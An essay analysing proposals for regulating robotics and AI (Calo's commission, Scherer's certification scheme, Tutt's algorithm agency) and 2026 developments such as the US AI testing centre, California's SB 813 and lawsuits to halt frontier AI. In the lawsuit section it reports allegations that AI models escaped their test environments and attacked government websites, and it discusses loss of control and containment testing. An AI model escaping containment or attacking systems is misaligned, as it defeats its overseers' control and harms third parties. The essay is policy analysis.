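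This dispute matters little to the pedestrian with the broken leg, because neither scholar would hold the robot responsible and both want rules that divide responsibility among people and companies. It matters more for the design of a regulator or advisory body, whose scope has to be defined. If embodiment makes robots special, a robotics commission can cover robots and leave out programs that only write text or trade shares, but if Balkin is right, that boundary will soon be in the wrong place.

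Calo's proposal was already closer to Balkin's view than the word "robotics" suggests. He wanted the commission to advise on trading algorithms, and he described robots as acting on the world "physically, or at least directly", which includes much software. Later events support Balkin's view, since the federal body that most resembles Calo's commission tests AI models, most of which have no physical form. Cofone (2018) nevertheless used the three qualities as a framework for deciding what AI agents should be compared with in law, and divided emergence into agency and unpredictability.

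### Toyota and the federal patchwork

Calo's 2014 paper, published by the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, opens with complaints of sudden acceleration in Toyota cars. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which regulates car safety, had found that floor mats could trap the accelerator pedal, which explained some of the accidents. Other experts suspected the software. Congress told the Department of Transportation, the agency's parent, to look for electronic causes, but the agency lacked the expertise to untangle the car's software and hardware. It therefore asked NASA, which builds partly autonomous machines and sends them to other planets. In February 2011 the transport secretary, Ray LaHood, announced that NASA's engineers had cleared the software.

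Calo thought the government should not rely on NASA to investigate car faults, since its engineers cannot stop work on a Mars robot each time a car malfunctions. He also treated NASA's report as having answered the question, although an Oklahoma jury later found against Toyota. A permanent body of experts might have investigated sooner and explained its findings to the court, but a jury could still have disagreed.

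Calo also complains that agencies, states and courts were each dealing with robots separately and learning little from each other. His clearest example is Nevada, which in 2011 passed the first state law on driverless cars. The law defined an autonomous vehicle as one in which artificial intelligence takes over from a human operator in any respect. Commentators pointed out that this covered cars already on sale, such as those that brake by themselves to avoid a crash, and would have imposed heavy duties on their makers. Nevada had to repeal and replace the definition.

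The Federal Aviation Administration first tried to avoid the question of drones and privacy, on the ground that its expertise was in safety, and took it up formally only under heavy outside pressure. Legislators who worried about surveillance wrote laws against unmanned aircraft. Those laws left the police free to use a robot that climbs walls or one that an officer can throw through a window, and Calo adds that they would not even cover a bird with a camera attached.

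The Securities and Exchange Commission had been studying high-speed trading for years, but Calo thought it was no closer to a solution than it had been just after the "flash crash" of 2010, when the stock market lost a significant part of its value within minutes. He also describes a harder case, in which a trader gives a learning program a mass of seemingly innocent data and the program combines it into something the law would treat as inside information. The trader profits without knowing why, and may be safe from prosecution because the rules apply only to people who are aware of what they are using.

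Two less familiar cases concern the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The FCC had spent ten years considering "cognitive radios", which choose their own frequency and power. These would let more devices share the airwaves, but a faulty or hacked one could drown out an ambulance crew's radio. The FDA may have moved too quickly. Some critics thought it had approved robotic surgery by treating it as a version of keyhole surgery, although a robot can malfunction, which keeps the patient under anaesthetic for longer while the surgeons take over by hand.

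A shortage of expertise explains some of these cases better than others. An engineer could have quickly corrected Nevada's definition. The communications regulator had to judge technical claims from companies and the Navy, which all had a stake in the outcome, so a neutral adviser would have been valuable. But the aviation regulator neglected privacy largely because it saw its job as safety. An adviser could have pointed out the problem, but only Congress could have changed the agency's job.

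### What the commission would do

Calo calls the commission a thought experiment and endorses it only tentatively. It would start with a few engineers and computer scientists working alongside experts in law and policy. He hopes that a decent salary and the glamour of working on robotics would attract people who would otherwise stay in industry or universities.

Besides recruiting such people, the commission would direct federal money into basic robotics research. It would advise federal, state and local lawmakers and other agencies, such as the Department of Transportation on driverless cars and the aviation regulator on drones. It would bring together companies, academics, officials and campaign groups from the United States and abroad. It would also file *amicus curiae* ("friend of the court") briefs, which offer a judge information or argument from someone who is not a party to the case.

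In the crossing crash from the previous section, a brief of this kind could explain to the judge how the car's sensors and software work together, and whether failures that nobody can reproduce are common in such systems. It would not decide who owes the woman her $500,000, so she would still need a rule such as Vladeck's or Abbott's, and someone to sue. But a public brief would cost her nothing, which would slightly ease Hubbard's worry about injured people who cannot afford experts.

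The commission would have no power to fine companies, license products or order recalls. Calo distinguishes it from enforcement agencies such as the Food and Drug Administration, which Tutt later used as the model for a regulator that could keep some algorithms off the market. Calo writes that a general enforcement regime for robotics and AI would be "highly undesirable" so early, and he sees no need yet for special rules about robots. He was friendlier to manufacturers on liability than Vladeck was, having argued in 2011 that companies selling open robots, which buyers can reprogram, should be immune from lawsuits over what buyers do with them.

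### Objections and answers

When Calo described the idea in public, people usually asked whether the country needed another agency. He concedes that agencies can be inefficient and that the industries they oversee sometimes capture them, but he thinks this is an argument about agencies in general. The United States had created new bodies for radio, railways and aviation, and he sees no reason to think it will not create more.

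*Do We Really Need a Federal Robotics Commission?*, published in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, accepts that Calo did not want an enforcement agency but predicts that the commissioners would gradually seek larger budgets and more power. It warns that the commission could do to robots what the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has done to nuclear power.

Calo answers worries about regulation by saying that a repository of expertise has no power to stop anyone, and that better advice would save other agencies from "avoidable errors". He weakens this answer by adding that the commission would not make rules "at least not in any initial incarnation", and that he wants the government to have the kernel of an agency that could one day regulate robotics "in earnest". So *Reason* describes a possibility that Calo had partly planned for. The nuclear comparison is still poor, because the Nuclear Regulatory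 Commission has always had the power to license reactors. A closer precedent is the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on science and technology and never became a regulator before Congress closed it in the 1990s. Calo mentions it in a footnote and says that one version of his idea would revive it.

In *When it comes to regulating robotics, multiple questions are at issue* (2014), published by Robohub, *The Robot Report* publisher Frank Tobe complained that Calo had left out the National Robotics Initiative, two congressional caucuses, a national roadmap for robotics and the coordinating work of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. These efforts were making progress, if slowly, and he thought that proceeding without them would waste an opportunity.

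Tobe is right about the research money, since the National Robotics Initiative was already paying for the kind of work that Calo wanted the commission to fund. He is less fair about the White House office, because the Brookings paper discusses both that office and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's measurement and standards laboratory. Calo admits that either could hold the necessary knowledge, but argues that scattered expertise would make less sense as robots became more important, and that a body used to advising on one subject, such as standards, would be awkward as a general adviser. The groups on Tobe's list also were not offering courts and state legislatures the technical help that Nevada had needed.

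Tobe also remarks that nobody can regulate robots without first defining them. The novelist Cory Doctorow had made a related point in the *Guardian* in April 2014, writing that he could not think of a legal principle that would suit robots but not computers. In response, Calo points to the embodiment of robots and to the economic loss doctrine. He adds that the answer hardly matters for the commission, because even if robots are only computers, they increasingly act on the world without a person's involvement, and few people in government understand them.

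### The US AI Safety Institute and its later names

Congress never created a robotics commission. The nearest thing to one is the US AI Safety Institute, which the Commerce Department set up within NIST in 2023. In 2025 the department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. ARI's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, a statement from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, welcomed this as a new name for the same core mission. By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The latest name comes from President Trump's campaign to replace "AI" with "SI", for "super intelligence", which Hendrix (2026) describes in *Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence' Matter?*

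Like the commission Calo proposed, the centre has no enforcement power. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, it makes voluntary agreements with AI developers, tests what their systems can do, and helps write guidelines and voluntary standards. Its tests focus on national security risks, such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. It also assesses foreign AI systems and represents the United States abroad in opposing regulation that the government considers burdensome.

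Advising other federal agencies is the task in Calo's proposal that the centre comes closest to performing. It develops testing methods with the departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and with the intelligence agencies. In October 2026 the company Scale AI published DualChem, a test it made with the centre to help agencies judge the risks of AI models in chemistry (FedScoop, *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, 2026). The centre also does some convening as the AI industry's main point of contact with the government. In November it asked for public comments on a draft guide, announced in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026).

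As of 2026, the centre's published duties do not mention robots, and they do not include funding basic research, filing briefs in court or advising state legislatures on questions such as how to define a driverless car. They do include testing, which was not on Calo's list, although NASA did testing for the car regulator in the Toyota inquiry.

The centre is also weak. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November, calls it "tiny" and puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives. The government hired a director in April 2026 and dismissed him within days. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that his successor, Fall, resigned in July after three months and that the director of NIST took over temporarily. Calo hoped that interesting work and decent pay would be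 enough to attract the best engineers, but he did not consider how quickly the political appointees above them might change.

Calo wanted a "neutral government body", and the centre's neutrality is now in doubt. The Associated Press reports that officials there have recently had to answer informally to a White House office. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that the administration planned in October to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress the centre's findings to suit the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money.

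The Associated Press found that the centre has also stopped publishing its research. In June, Senator Budd's office (2026) released a letter asking the White House about reports that the centre had been ordered to stop publishing its findings on the most advanced models. Secrecy may be sensible when a test shows how a model could help someone make a weapon. But Calo's commission was supposed to advise courts, states and the public as well as federal officials, and it could not do that without sharing its findings with them.

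Other agencies have meanwhile taken over part of the work. In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, that put the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency in charge of arrangements for releasing the most advanced models, with the Commerce Department in a consulting role. The law firm Ropes & Gray notes in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) that the National Security Agency will run secret tests to decide which models are covered. The scheme is voluntary and expressly includes no power to license models or clear them for release.

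In October Trump also announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its members include the vice-president and the treasury secretary, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026). Calo had complained that agencies were not talking to each other about robots. For AI, the administration has responded with a group of senior politicians and officials, whereas Calo would have started with engineers.

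So far the centre's history gives little support to *Reason*'s prediction. After three years it has a small budget, no permanent director and no power over companies, and its independence has shrunk. But there is pressure for it to grow. Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman from California, has said that it probably needs close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. In June 2026 a House panel advanced his bill to give the centre a basis in statute and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill also provides for a study of whether the centre should become an agency of the Commerce Department and what additional authority Congress should give it (House Science Committee, 2026).

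## Scherer's proposal to trade certification for limited liability

Scherer proposed a federal agency that would test AI systems and certify those it found safe, whereas Calo's commission could only have given advice. Companies would want certification because it would limit their liability. If a certified system hurt someone, its maker would pay only if the victim proved negligence. A company could still sell an uncertified system, but it would have to pay for any harm the system caused, however careful it had been.

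The scheme covers all kinds of AI, from driverless cars to trading programs. Scherer treats AI as a source of public risk, Peter Huber's term for mass-produced, widespread dangers that the people exposed to them can neither understand nor control. Nuclear power and industrial pollution were the usual examples. Most of the article explains why AI would be harder to regulate than those, and which part of government should regulate it.

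### Why AI is hard to regulate

A law on AI has to define AI, and Scherer could find no definition that would work. People tend to change what they count as intelligence. When a computer beat the world's best chess player in 1997, many concluded that chess had not required intelligence. Some researchers define AI as a machine that pursues goals, but a simple stamping machine arguably has a goal too. A definition based on rational action would cover harmless chess programs and miss an irrational program that was dangerous because nobody could predict it. Scherer settles for defining AI as machines that do things for which a person would need intelligence. He calls this definition "blissfully circular" and leaves the agency to find a better one.

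Scherer's scheme applies strict liability to every uncertified system that meets its definition of AI, so the choice of definition matters. If the definition is too broad, the maker of a spam filter has to seek certification or face strict liability.

AI also does useful things its designers don't foresee, which Calo called emergence. C-Path, a program that analysed breast cancer samples, found that the tissue around the cancer cells predicted a patient's outcome better than the cells themselves, contrary to medical opinion. When a machine's unexpected behaviour hurts someone, a court might decide that what the machine learned after its sale was a *superseding cause*, a later event that frees the original designer from liability, and the victim might then have nobody to sue. Scherer also worries that the people responsible for a system could lose control of it (local loss of control), or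 that nobody at all could control it (general loss of control).

The other difficulties come from the way people develop AI, which Scherer describes as discreet, diffuse, discrete and opaque. Development is *discreet* when it needs little visible equipment. Anyone with a computer and an Internet connection can write AI code in a garage, whereas a nuclear plant is hard to hide. Development is *diffuse* when the people working on one component may be far apart. On a single day in April 2015, nine people in at least four countries changed the code of scikit-learn, a free machine-learning library. Development is *discrete* when people design separate components at different times and places without coordinating, as when a company builds a product on a library whose developers don't know about the product. It is *opaque* when outsiders can't see how the system works, perhaps because the code is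 a trade secret. By contrast, mechanics know how the roughly 30,000 parts of a car fit together.

Scherer thought the law could cope with separate components and opaque code. Courts have long divided liability among the makers of a car's parts, and a legislature could require companies to publish their code. He thought hidden or geographically scattered development would be harder to regulate, because a regulator can't inspect a project it doesn't know about, and a company that dislikes one country's rules can move its programmers to another.

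Opacity has proved the harder problem. Scherer was thinking mainly of secrecy, but publishing a modern AI model's code would not reveal much, because its behaviour depends on billions of numbers, set during training, that even its developers struggle to explain.

### Whether developers stay visible

Scherer still expected regulators to be able to find the important developers, because large companies were buying up AI companies. Google paid $500 million for the British company DeepMind in January 2014, one of more than a dozen AI and robotics firms it bought in two years.

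He added that size would matter even more if advanced AI turned out to need great computing power. He cited an estimate that the human brain performs about a billion billion operations a second, some thirty times as many as the fastest supercomputer of 2015. Governments, state-owned enterprises, research institutions and very large companies ran most of the world's top machines. Scherer wrote that if this continued, only national governments and large corporations might be able to build strong AI for many years.

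For the most advanced models, this was a good forecast. Training one takes data centres full of specialised chips. When nonprofit groups sued in November 2026 to stop the development of such models, they could easily identify the developers. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) lists five defendants: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division. The list is incomplete, since it is awkward to sue a Chinese developer in a California court, but it is short and all the defendants are well known.

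The forecast is less accurate once training is over. Some companies publish a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how it behaves. People can then copy the model and alter it on much smaller computers without telling anyone. Scherer's worries about discreet and diffuse work apply fully to these alterations. A regulator can easily discover who is training a frontier model, but would have difficulty discovering who has altered it after its weights were published.

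### Legislatures, agencies and courts

Scherer gives each branch of government the work he thinks it does best. Legislators are elected, so they should decide how much risk is acceptable and whether some decisions, such as those of soldiers and police officers, should always be left to people. But they have little time to learn about technology. After the 2012 elections, the Democratic Party's campaign committee advised new members of Congress to spend four to five hours a day on fundraising calls and similar outreach, about twice the time party leaders expected them to spend on hearings and votes, or on meeting constituents. Legislators can make up for this by handing the details to an agency, and can take the job back if the agency does it badly.

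An agency can hire specialists, study a whole industry and make rules before anyone gets hurt. But Scherer acknowledges that when a technology is new, the people building it may be the only ones who understand it, and companies can outbid the government for them. To change a rule, a federal agency must also prepare an analysis, get approval from a White House office and invite public comment. By the time it finishes, the product may be obsolete or may already have hurt someone.

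Courts are good at finding out what happened in a particular accident, because each side can force the other to hand over documents. Scherer thinks they are bad at judging a technology as a whole. Victims' lawyers choose cases by their likely payout rather than by how much harm they would prevent. A jury may hear about one disastrous trade by an investment program and never learn that the program made money for the same client overall. It also hears from experts hired by the two sides, and a rich litigant can find an expert to say almost anything.

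Scherer also writes that tort cases "cannot be brought until after harm occurs", and that the law then develops slowly and differently in each state. He accepts that this might be adequate if AI keeps improving gradually, but he thinks judges could not be expected to plan ahead if progress sped up.

### The Artificial Intelligence Development Act

Scherer calls his proposed statute the Artificial Intelligence Development Act. Its stated purpose would be to make AI safe, secure, open to human control and aligned with human interests. It would create an independent agency made up of a Board of Governors and a staff of AI specialists. The president would appoint the Board with the approval of Congress, and the Board would make the rules after public hearings. The staff would decide which AI systems to certify. The Board would also define AI and review the definition periodically, but Congress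 would have to ratify the definition because it sets the limits of the agency's power.

A company would begin by testing its system in a closed environment. If the company followed the agency's rules, the tests would be exempt from strict liability. The rules might forbid testing on networked computers, robots, machines with access to a 3-D printer, or systems above a certain level of computing power. These limits are meant to stop the system from affecting anything outside the test environment.

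To apply for a certificate, the company would then have to submit the complete source code, a description of the hardware and software on which it had tested the system, the test results, and anything else relevant to safety. The agency would run its own tests and judge the system against published standards, such as the risk of physical harm, the alignment of the system's goals and the means of keeping it under human control. It could certify a system for some uses only and offer a faster route for new versions or new uses, such as a move from cars to aircraft. Programs on the market a year before the law passed would normally be exempt, though the agency could set up a way to review any that looked dangerous.

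| | Certified system | Uncertified system |
|---|---|---|
| What the victim must prove | That a company was negligent | That the system caused the harm |
| Who can owe damages | Companies that were negligent | Every company that developed, distributed, sold or operated it, jointly and severally |
| If none of them can pay | The victim can claim from the agency's fund | The victim bears the loss |

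Ordinary product liability law, which requires proof of a defect, falls between the rules for certified and uncertified systems. The rule for uncertified systems resembles Vladeck's common enterprise theory, as Scherer acknowledges, but it applies to every accident, not just unexplained ones. Scherer avoids the term "common enterprise" because the firms that make an AI system's components may be unconnected.

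The fund would pay victims who had won a negligence claim over a certified system if every company involved was insolvent. Its money would come from the agency's fees or from Congress. Whenever a victim won a claim over the design of a certified system, the agency would also have to publish a report, like those that federal investigators write after air accidents.

Courts would decide individual claims and settle disputes about modified products. Suppose a robotics firm sells a certified delivery robot to a dealer, the dealer changes the software to make it faster, and a courier company runs it. The robot breaks a pedestrian's leg. At a pretrial hearing, a judge finds that the dealer's change made the robot differ from its certified version. The dealer and the courier company are therefore strictly liable, and the pedestrian can collect full damages from either. To recover from the robotics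 firm, she must prove negligence, but only if the firm's contract forbade the dealer to modify the robot.

This works well for a change that somebody made on a known date, but badly for a robot that keeps learning. After a year on the pavements, it may behave quite differently from when the agency tested it, even though nobody has changed its code. Scherer explains earlier in the article why such machines are unpredictable, but he doesn't say when one stops being the certified version.

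### What a certificate is worth

Suppose a company expects its robots to cause 100 accidents that each cost a victim $50,000. Without a certificate, the company pays for all of them, a total of $5 million. With one, it pays only when a victim can prove negligence. If 30% of the victims can prove it, the company pays $1.5 million. It saves $3.5 million, so a certificate that costs $2 million in testing and fees is worth buying.

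The other 70 victims get nothing, and the company saves the $3.5 million they lose, so it would buy the certificate even if the testing prevented no accidents. For society as a whole, the $2 million is well spent only if certification prevents at least 40 of the 100 accidents, so the scheme depends on the agency's standards being good.

Another problem with the example is that certification is most valuable to the companies whose negligence is hardest to prove, which are likely to be the ones with the most opaque systems. If only 10% of victims could prove negligence, the certificate would save the company $4.5 million. If 60% could, it would save just $2 million, and the company would gain nothing by buying it. The disclosures to the agency might correct this problem if victims could use them in court, but Scherer does not say whether they could.

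Certification may also make a company less careful afterwards. Suppose the company discovers a $500,000 repair that would prevent 20 accidents, a year after certification. Under strict liability, the repair saves the company $1 million in damages, so it goes ahead. Under negligence, if only 30% of those victims would have won, the repair saves $300,000 and the company skips it. A court that learned of the decision would probably call it negligent, so the company still has an incentive to make the repair, but only if victims can find out what it knew.

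Liability gives a firm much less incentive to guard against a catastrophe it couldn't pay for. Suppose a firm with $1 billion in assets has a system with a 1-in-10,000 chance of doing $100 billion of harm. The expected harm is $10 million, but the firm can't lose more than it owns, so it expects to pay at most $100,000. A $1 million precaution that removed the danger would prevent expected harm worth ten times its cost, but the firm would have no financial reason to take it. Nor would the firm pay $2 million for a certificate that protects it from an expected bill of $100,000.

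Joint and several liability helps a little. If the firm sells through a distributor with $50 billion in assets, the victims can sue the distributor too, which gives it a strong reason to ask whether the system is safe. But the two companies' combined assets would still cover only about half the loss.

The fund would not cover the shortfall. Scherer wants it to hold enough for its "anticipated obligations". On these figures, there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that the firm would leave up to $99 billion unpaid, so the fund might set aside $9.9 million for it. If the disaster happened, that would cover a ten-thousandth of the shortfall, and Congress would have to find the rest. Victims of an uncertified system could not claim on the fund. A private insurer would have the same trouble, because it could not spread a $100 billion loss across a few small customers and would have no record of past disasters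 to base a price on.

Scherer partly concedes this near the end of the article, where he suggests that if AI poses a catastrophic risk, the government might need to approve each system before sale, as it does with medicines. He also mentions compulsory insurance, public money for safety research, and laws requiring companies to publish their code. He wants to "start a conversation" and considers several of these ideas at least as plausible as his own proposal.

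### Capture, stale expertise and private regulators

Companies have reason to lobby a regulator that grants something valuable. In the example, one certificate is worth $3.5 million to one company, which could spend a lot on lobbying for lenient standards. Scherer accepts that rich companies have more influence over legislatures, agencies and courts. His safeguards are an independent board, published standards and the reports after each successful lawsuit. The reports would embarrass an agency that certified bad designs. The fund might also help, since the agency would have to pay some of the victims of its mistakes.

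Expertise is harder to protect. Scherer notes that the main approach to AI research had changed repeatedly in six decades, and that experts on current systems might struggle to assess later ones. His own examples of testing rules are now outdated. Read literally, a ban on testing with networked computers or great computing power would make leading models impossible to test, because they run on large numbers of networked chips. Scherer did foresee that the rules would need quick repairs, and his proposal lets the agency change its testing rules at once and consult the public afterwards.

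Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, would give much of this work to private companies. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), they propose that government set the results it wants, such as a maximum accident rate, and license private regulators to achieve them. AI developers would have to buy oversight from a licensed regulator but could choose which one. Competition would give the regulators a reason to find cheaper and better methods, and they could pay industry salaries to get good engineers. The government would monitor the regulators and withdraw the licence of any whose clients did too much harm.

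This is a plausible answer to stale expertise, but it makes capture easier because a developer that thinks its regulator too strict can switch to a more lenient one. The government should be able to prevent this by withdrawing lax regulators' licences where harm is frequent enough to count. If one regulator's clients cause twice as many car crashes as another's, the government will notice. But if a regulator overlooked a 1-in-10,000 chance of disaster, the disaster would almost certainly not happen, and the regulator would keep its licence.

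Hadfield and Clark differ from Scherer mainly in making oversight compulsory, so they do not need to offer limited liability as an incentive. Under their proposal, a firm with $1 billion in assets has to buy oversight even though the threat of damages would not have persuaded it to.

### California's SB 813

California came close to combining private certifiers with Scherer's trade. In March 2025, state senator Jerry McNerney replaced the contents of a bill on occupational therapists' records with a scheme for AI. Under the California Legislature's *California Senate Bill SB813* (2025), the attorney general would license private bodies to certify AI models and applications. If a certified system injured someone or damaged property, the certificate would be a complete defence unless the defendant had acted intentionally.

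McNerney's bill was far more generous to certified companies than Scherer's proposal. Under Scherer's proposal, the certified company still pays $1.5 million to the victims who can prove negligence, but under McNerney's bill it would have paid nothing. The bill would also have left companies without a certificate no worse off, because they would have stayed under existing law.

The main objections appear in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). The committee's staff imagined a company that buys certified software for its driverless cars, notices serious safety problems and puts the cars on the road anyway. If one of the cars killed a pedestrian, her family could not recover damages from the company or the developer. Companies that used certified AI would also have a reason not to look for faults, because knowing about them could make the harm seem intentional.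 The staff also warned that certifiers would compete for customers by lowering their standards, and noted that the bill's sponsor, an organisation named Fathom, hoped to become a certifier.

Under Scherer's rules, the family in the driverless car example could sue the careless company, so the example does not count against his proposal. The warning about competing certifiers is a fair objection to Hadfield and Clark, but it does not apply to Scherer's single public agency. The general point about weaker care after certification applies to all of them, though less strongly to Scherer.

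McNerney agreed to replace the complete defence with a presumption that a certified developer had taken due care, which a victim could rebut with evidence. This gave developers very little, because anyone suing for negligence already has to prove carelessness, and due care is no defence to a claim that a product was defective.

By January 2026 the bill had lost the presumption too. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) lists a state commission and independent verifiers among the bill's provisions, but no protection from liability. TechNet, a trade association for technology companies, correctly complained that the scheme now lacked "clear incentives", a problem Scherer could have predicted.

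Governor Gavin Newsom signed an even more limited version on 9 September 2026. According to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a state agency must write criteria by January 2028 for recognising "independent verification organizations", which are auditors with proven skill in assessing AI risks. Developers don't have to hire these auditors, and if they do, payment can't depend on the result. If someone later sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed the state's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

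The only part of the trade that remains is that a company can use an audit as evidence. If showing the jury an audit cut the number of successful claims in the example from 30 to 25, the company would save $250,000, far less than the audit's $2 million cost. Companies may still want an audit to reassure their customers. The Judiciary Committee's analysis suggested that this trust might be reward enough, but the law is too new for anyone to know whether it is.

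California's experience suggests that legislators find it hard to take rights away from injured people in return for a promise of safety. It doesn't show that Scherer's version would have failed, because nobody proposed it there. He would have made uncertified companies pay more and certified ones pay less. That might have appealed to the lawyers who opposed McNerney's bill, but it would surely have met even more resistance from the industry.

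### A lawsuit to stop development

Four nonprofit groups sued the five developers in San Francisco on 12 November 2026. They want a judge to freeze work on the most advanced models before a catastrophe happens. If courts can do that, Scherer was wrong to say that courts act only after harm.

The complaint described in Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful and unfair business practices. It alleges five unlawful practices. Two concern research: letting AI systems improve themselves, and developing AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. The other three are releasing systems that pose catastrophic risks, systems that hack other people's computers, and systems that can escape their developers' control. The groups also argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance,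 an unreasonable interference with the rights of the public. Much of their evidence consists of warnings from the companies' own leaders. As of 13 November, no court had ruled and no defendant had responded.

Scherer's account of courts is mostly about damages, which can be awarded only after an injury. It neglects injunctions, which order someone to do something or to stop. Judges can sometimes forbid a nuisance before it does harm, so his claim was too broad even when he made it. But past harm still matters in this case. A private group can sue under the Unfair Competition Law only if it has itself lost money or property, and the complaint also cites past events, including models that allegedly escaped from their test environments and attacked government websites. If those allegations are true, they also raise concerns about Scherer's closed testing.

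Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI in June 2026 and asked the judge in September to stop it from developing new models without outside oversight. The judge has not decided, but Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI told Reuters it paused training its most capable models after the filing and would not resume until it had more safeguards. The company may have had other reasons, and it could reverse its decision more easily than it could escape a court order. Still, the lawsuit appears to have influenced development before any ruling, which Scherer did not expect.

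His doubts about whether courts are suited to the job are more persuasive. To grant the freeze, a judge in San Francisco would have to weigh the dangers of frontier AI against its benefits for everyone, using evidence the two sides had selected. The judge could not commission independent tests as easily as an agency could, or write safety standards for a whole industry. Another lawsuit accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI company of illegally agreeing to slow AI development, so different courts may hear opposite complaints about how fast these companies are moving.

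## Tutt's proposal for an FDA for algorithms

Andrew Tutt proposed a federal agency that could keep the most dangerous AI systems off the market until their makers had shown them to be safe and effective. Scherer, by contrast, would have let companies sell uncertified AI as long as they accepted strict liability. Tutt presented the idea at a conference at Yale in 2016, when he was a lawyer at the US Department of Justice writing in a personal capacity, and published the full article in 2017.

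Tutt, in *An FDA for Algorithms*, defines an algorithm as a set of instructions a computer can carry out. He credits Calo's paper on a robotics commission but thinks, like Balkin, that regulation should not single out robots. He thinks changes in algorithms created the need for new rules, whether or not the algorithms controlled a moving machine. The same learning program might one day drive a car and fly a plane, and Watson, IBM's question-answering computer, might advise both doctors and bankers. A robotics regulator would cover the car and the plane but could easily miss the advice to bankers.

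Most algorithms don't worry Tutt, because a programmer wrote each step and can find the one that went wrong. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, judged positions by more than 8,000 features, most of which its programmers had chosen and weighted by hand. Giraffe, a chess program from 2015, instead worked out its own features. After 72 hours of playing against itself, it could judge positions about as well as programs that experts had refined for years.

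Tutt thinks such programs have two weaknesses: it is hard to predict what they will do and hard to explain afterwards why they did it. People are also hard to predict, but we evolved to understand each other and have no such instinct for machines (a point he takes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on long-term safety).

### Watson's Toronto and the Tesla crash

In 2011 Watson beat two of the best human players at the television quiz *Jeopardy!* For one clue in the category "U.S. Cities", the players had to name the city whose largest airport is named after a Second World War hero and whose second largest is named after a battle. Both humans answered Chicago, and Watson answered Toronto.

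IBM's engineers could only guess why Watson answered Toronto. Watson had learned that a category is a weak guide to the answer, some towns in the United States are called Toronto, and the Canadian city has a team in baseball's American League. Watson may also have failed to connect the names of Chicago's airports with the war. The engineers had no ready way to teach it to avoid repeating the mistake, but they were pleased that it had put very little confidence in its answer. A medical program that flagged its uncertain answers this way would be safer than one that didn't, even if nobody could explain those answers.

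Tutt's other example is a fatal crash in 2016, when a lorry turned left across the path of a Tesla running on Autopilot and the car did not brake. The car's radar and camera may have missed the lorry, or its software may have failed to distinguish the white trailer from the bright sky. The software may also have misclassified the trailer as a road sign or a bridge overhead, or detected the danger too late to stop. Tutt admits that the algorithms may not have failed.

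Watson is a better example than the crash, because engineers could have described the braking system's limit beforehand without understanding everything the software had learned. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration concluded in January 2017 that automatic braking systems of that generation were not designed to reliably handle vehicles crossing in front of them.

Tutt expects accidents that nobody can explain to become common, though Vladeck had suspected they might not occur at all. Tutt thinks tort law will be poorly suited to them. Suppose a company uses a learning program to choose job candidates, and the program rejects too many women. The cause could be a programmer's typing error, training data that reflects past discrimination, or chance. Even if a court finds the cause, it may not know whom to blame, because different firms may have written the program, sold the training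 data and adapted the result.

### Standards, disclosure and approval

The agency's mildest role would be to set standards. It would begin by sorting algorithms, so that it could leave most of them alone. Tutt offers this scale of complexity as one possibility:

| Type | Nickname | Description |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | White box | Follows fixed instructions, so its output is fully determined |
| 1 | Grey box | Not fully determined, but people can easily predict and explain how it varies |
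| 2 | Black box | Emergent behaviour that is difficult or impossible to predict or explain |
| 3 | Sentient | Can pass a Turing test, which he equates with reaching or exceeding human intelligence |
| 4 | Singularity | Can improve itself repeatedly |

The scale is a poor guide to danger because it leaves out how much harm an algorithm could do, which Tutt says the agency should also consider. A grey box that runs a power station could kill more people than a black box that recommends films. The label "sentient" is also wrong, since no one has shown that the chatbots that have passed versions of the Turing test feel anything. In that test, a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation.

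The agency would also set performance standards for algorithms. A hiring program might have to meet the existing "80% rule", under which regulators become suspicious if one group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the most successful group's. For a driverless car, Tutt's sample standard requires 95% statistical confidence of fewer than 1.13 fatal accidents and fewer than 80 injuries per 100 million miles, roughly the record of American drivers in 2012.

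The fatality standard would be very hard to meet before a car went on sale. Even with no fatal accidents, the test cars would have to drive about 265 million miles to give that much confidence. A fleet of 100 cars averaging 25 miles an hour, day and night, would need 12 years to cover that distance. The injury standard is much more practical, since fewer than 4 million miles without an injury would be enough. But a maker that substantially changed its software might have to start counting again.

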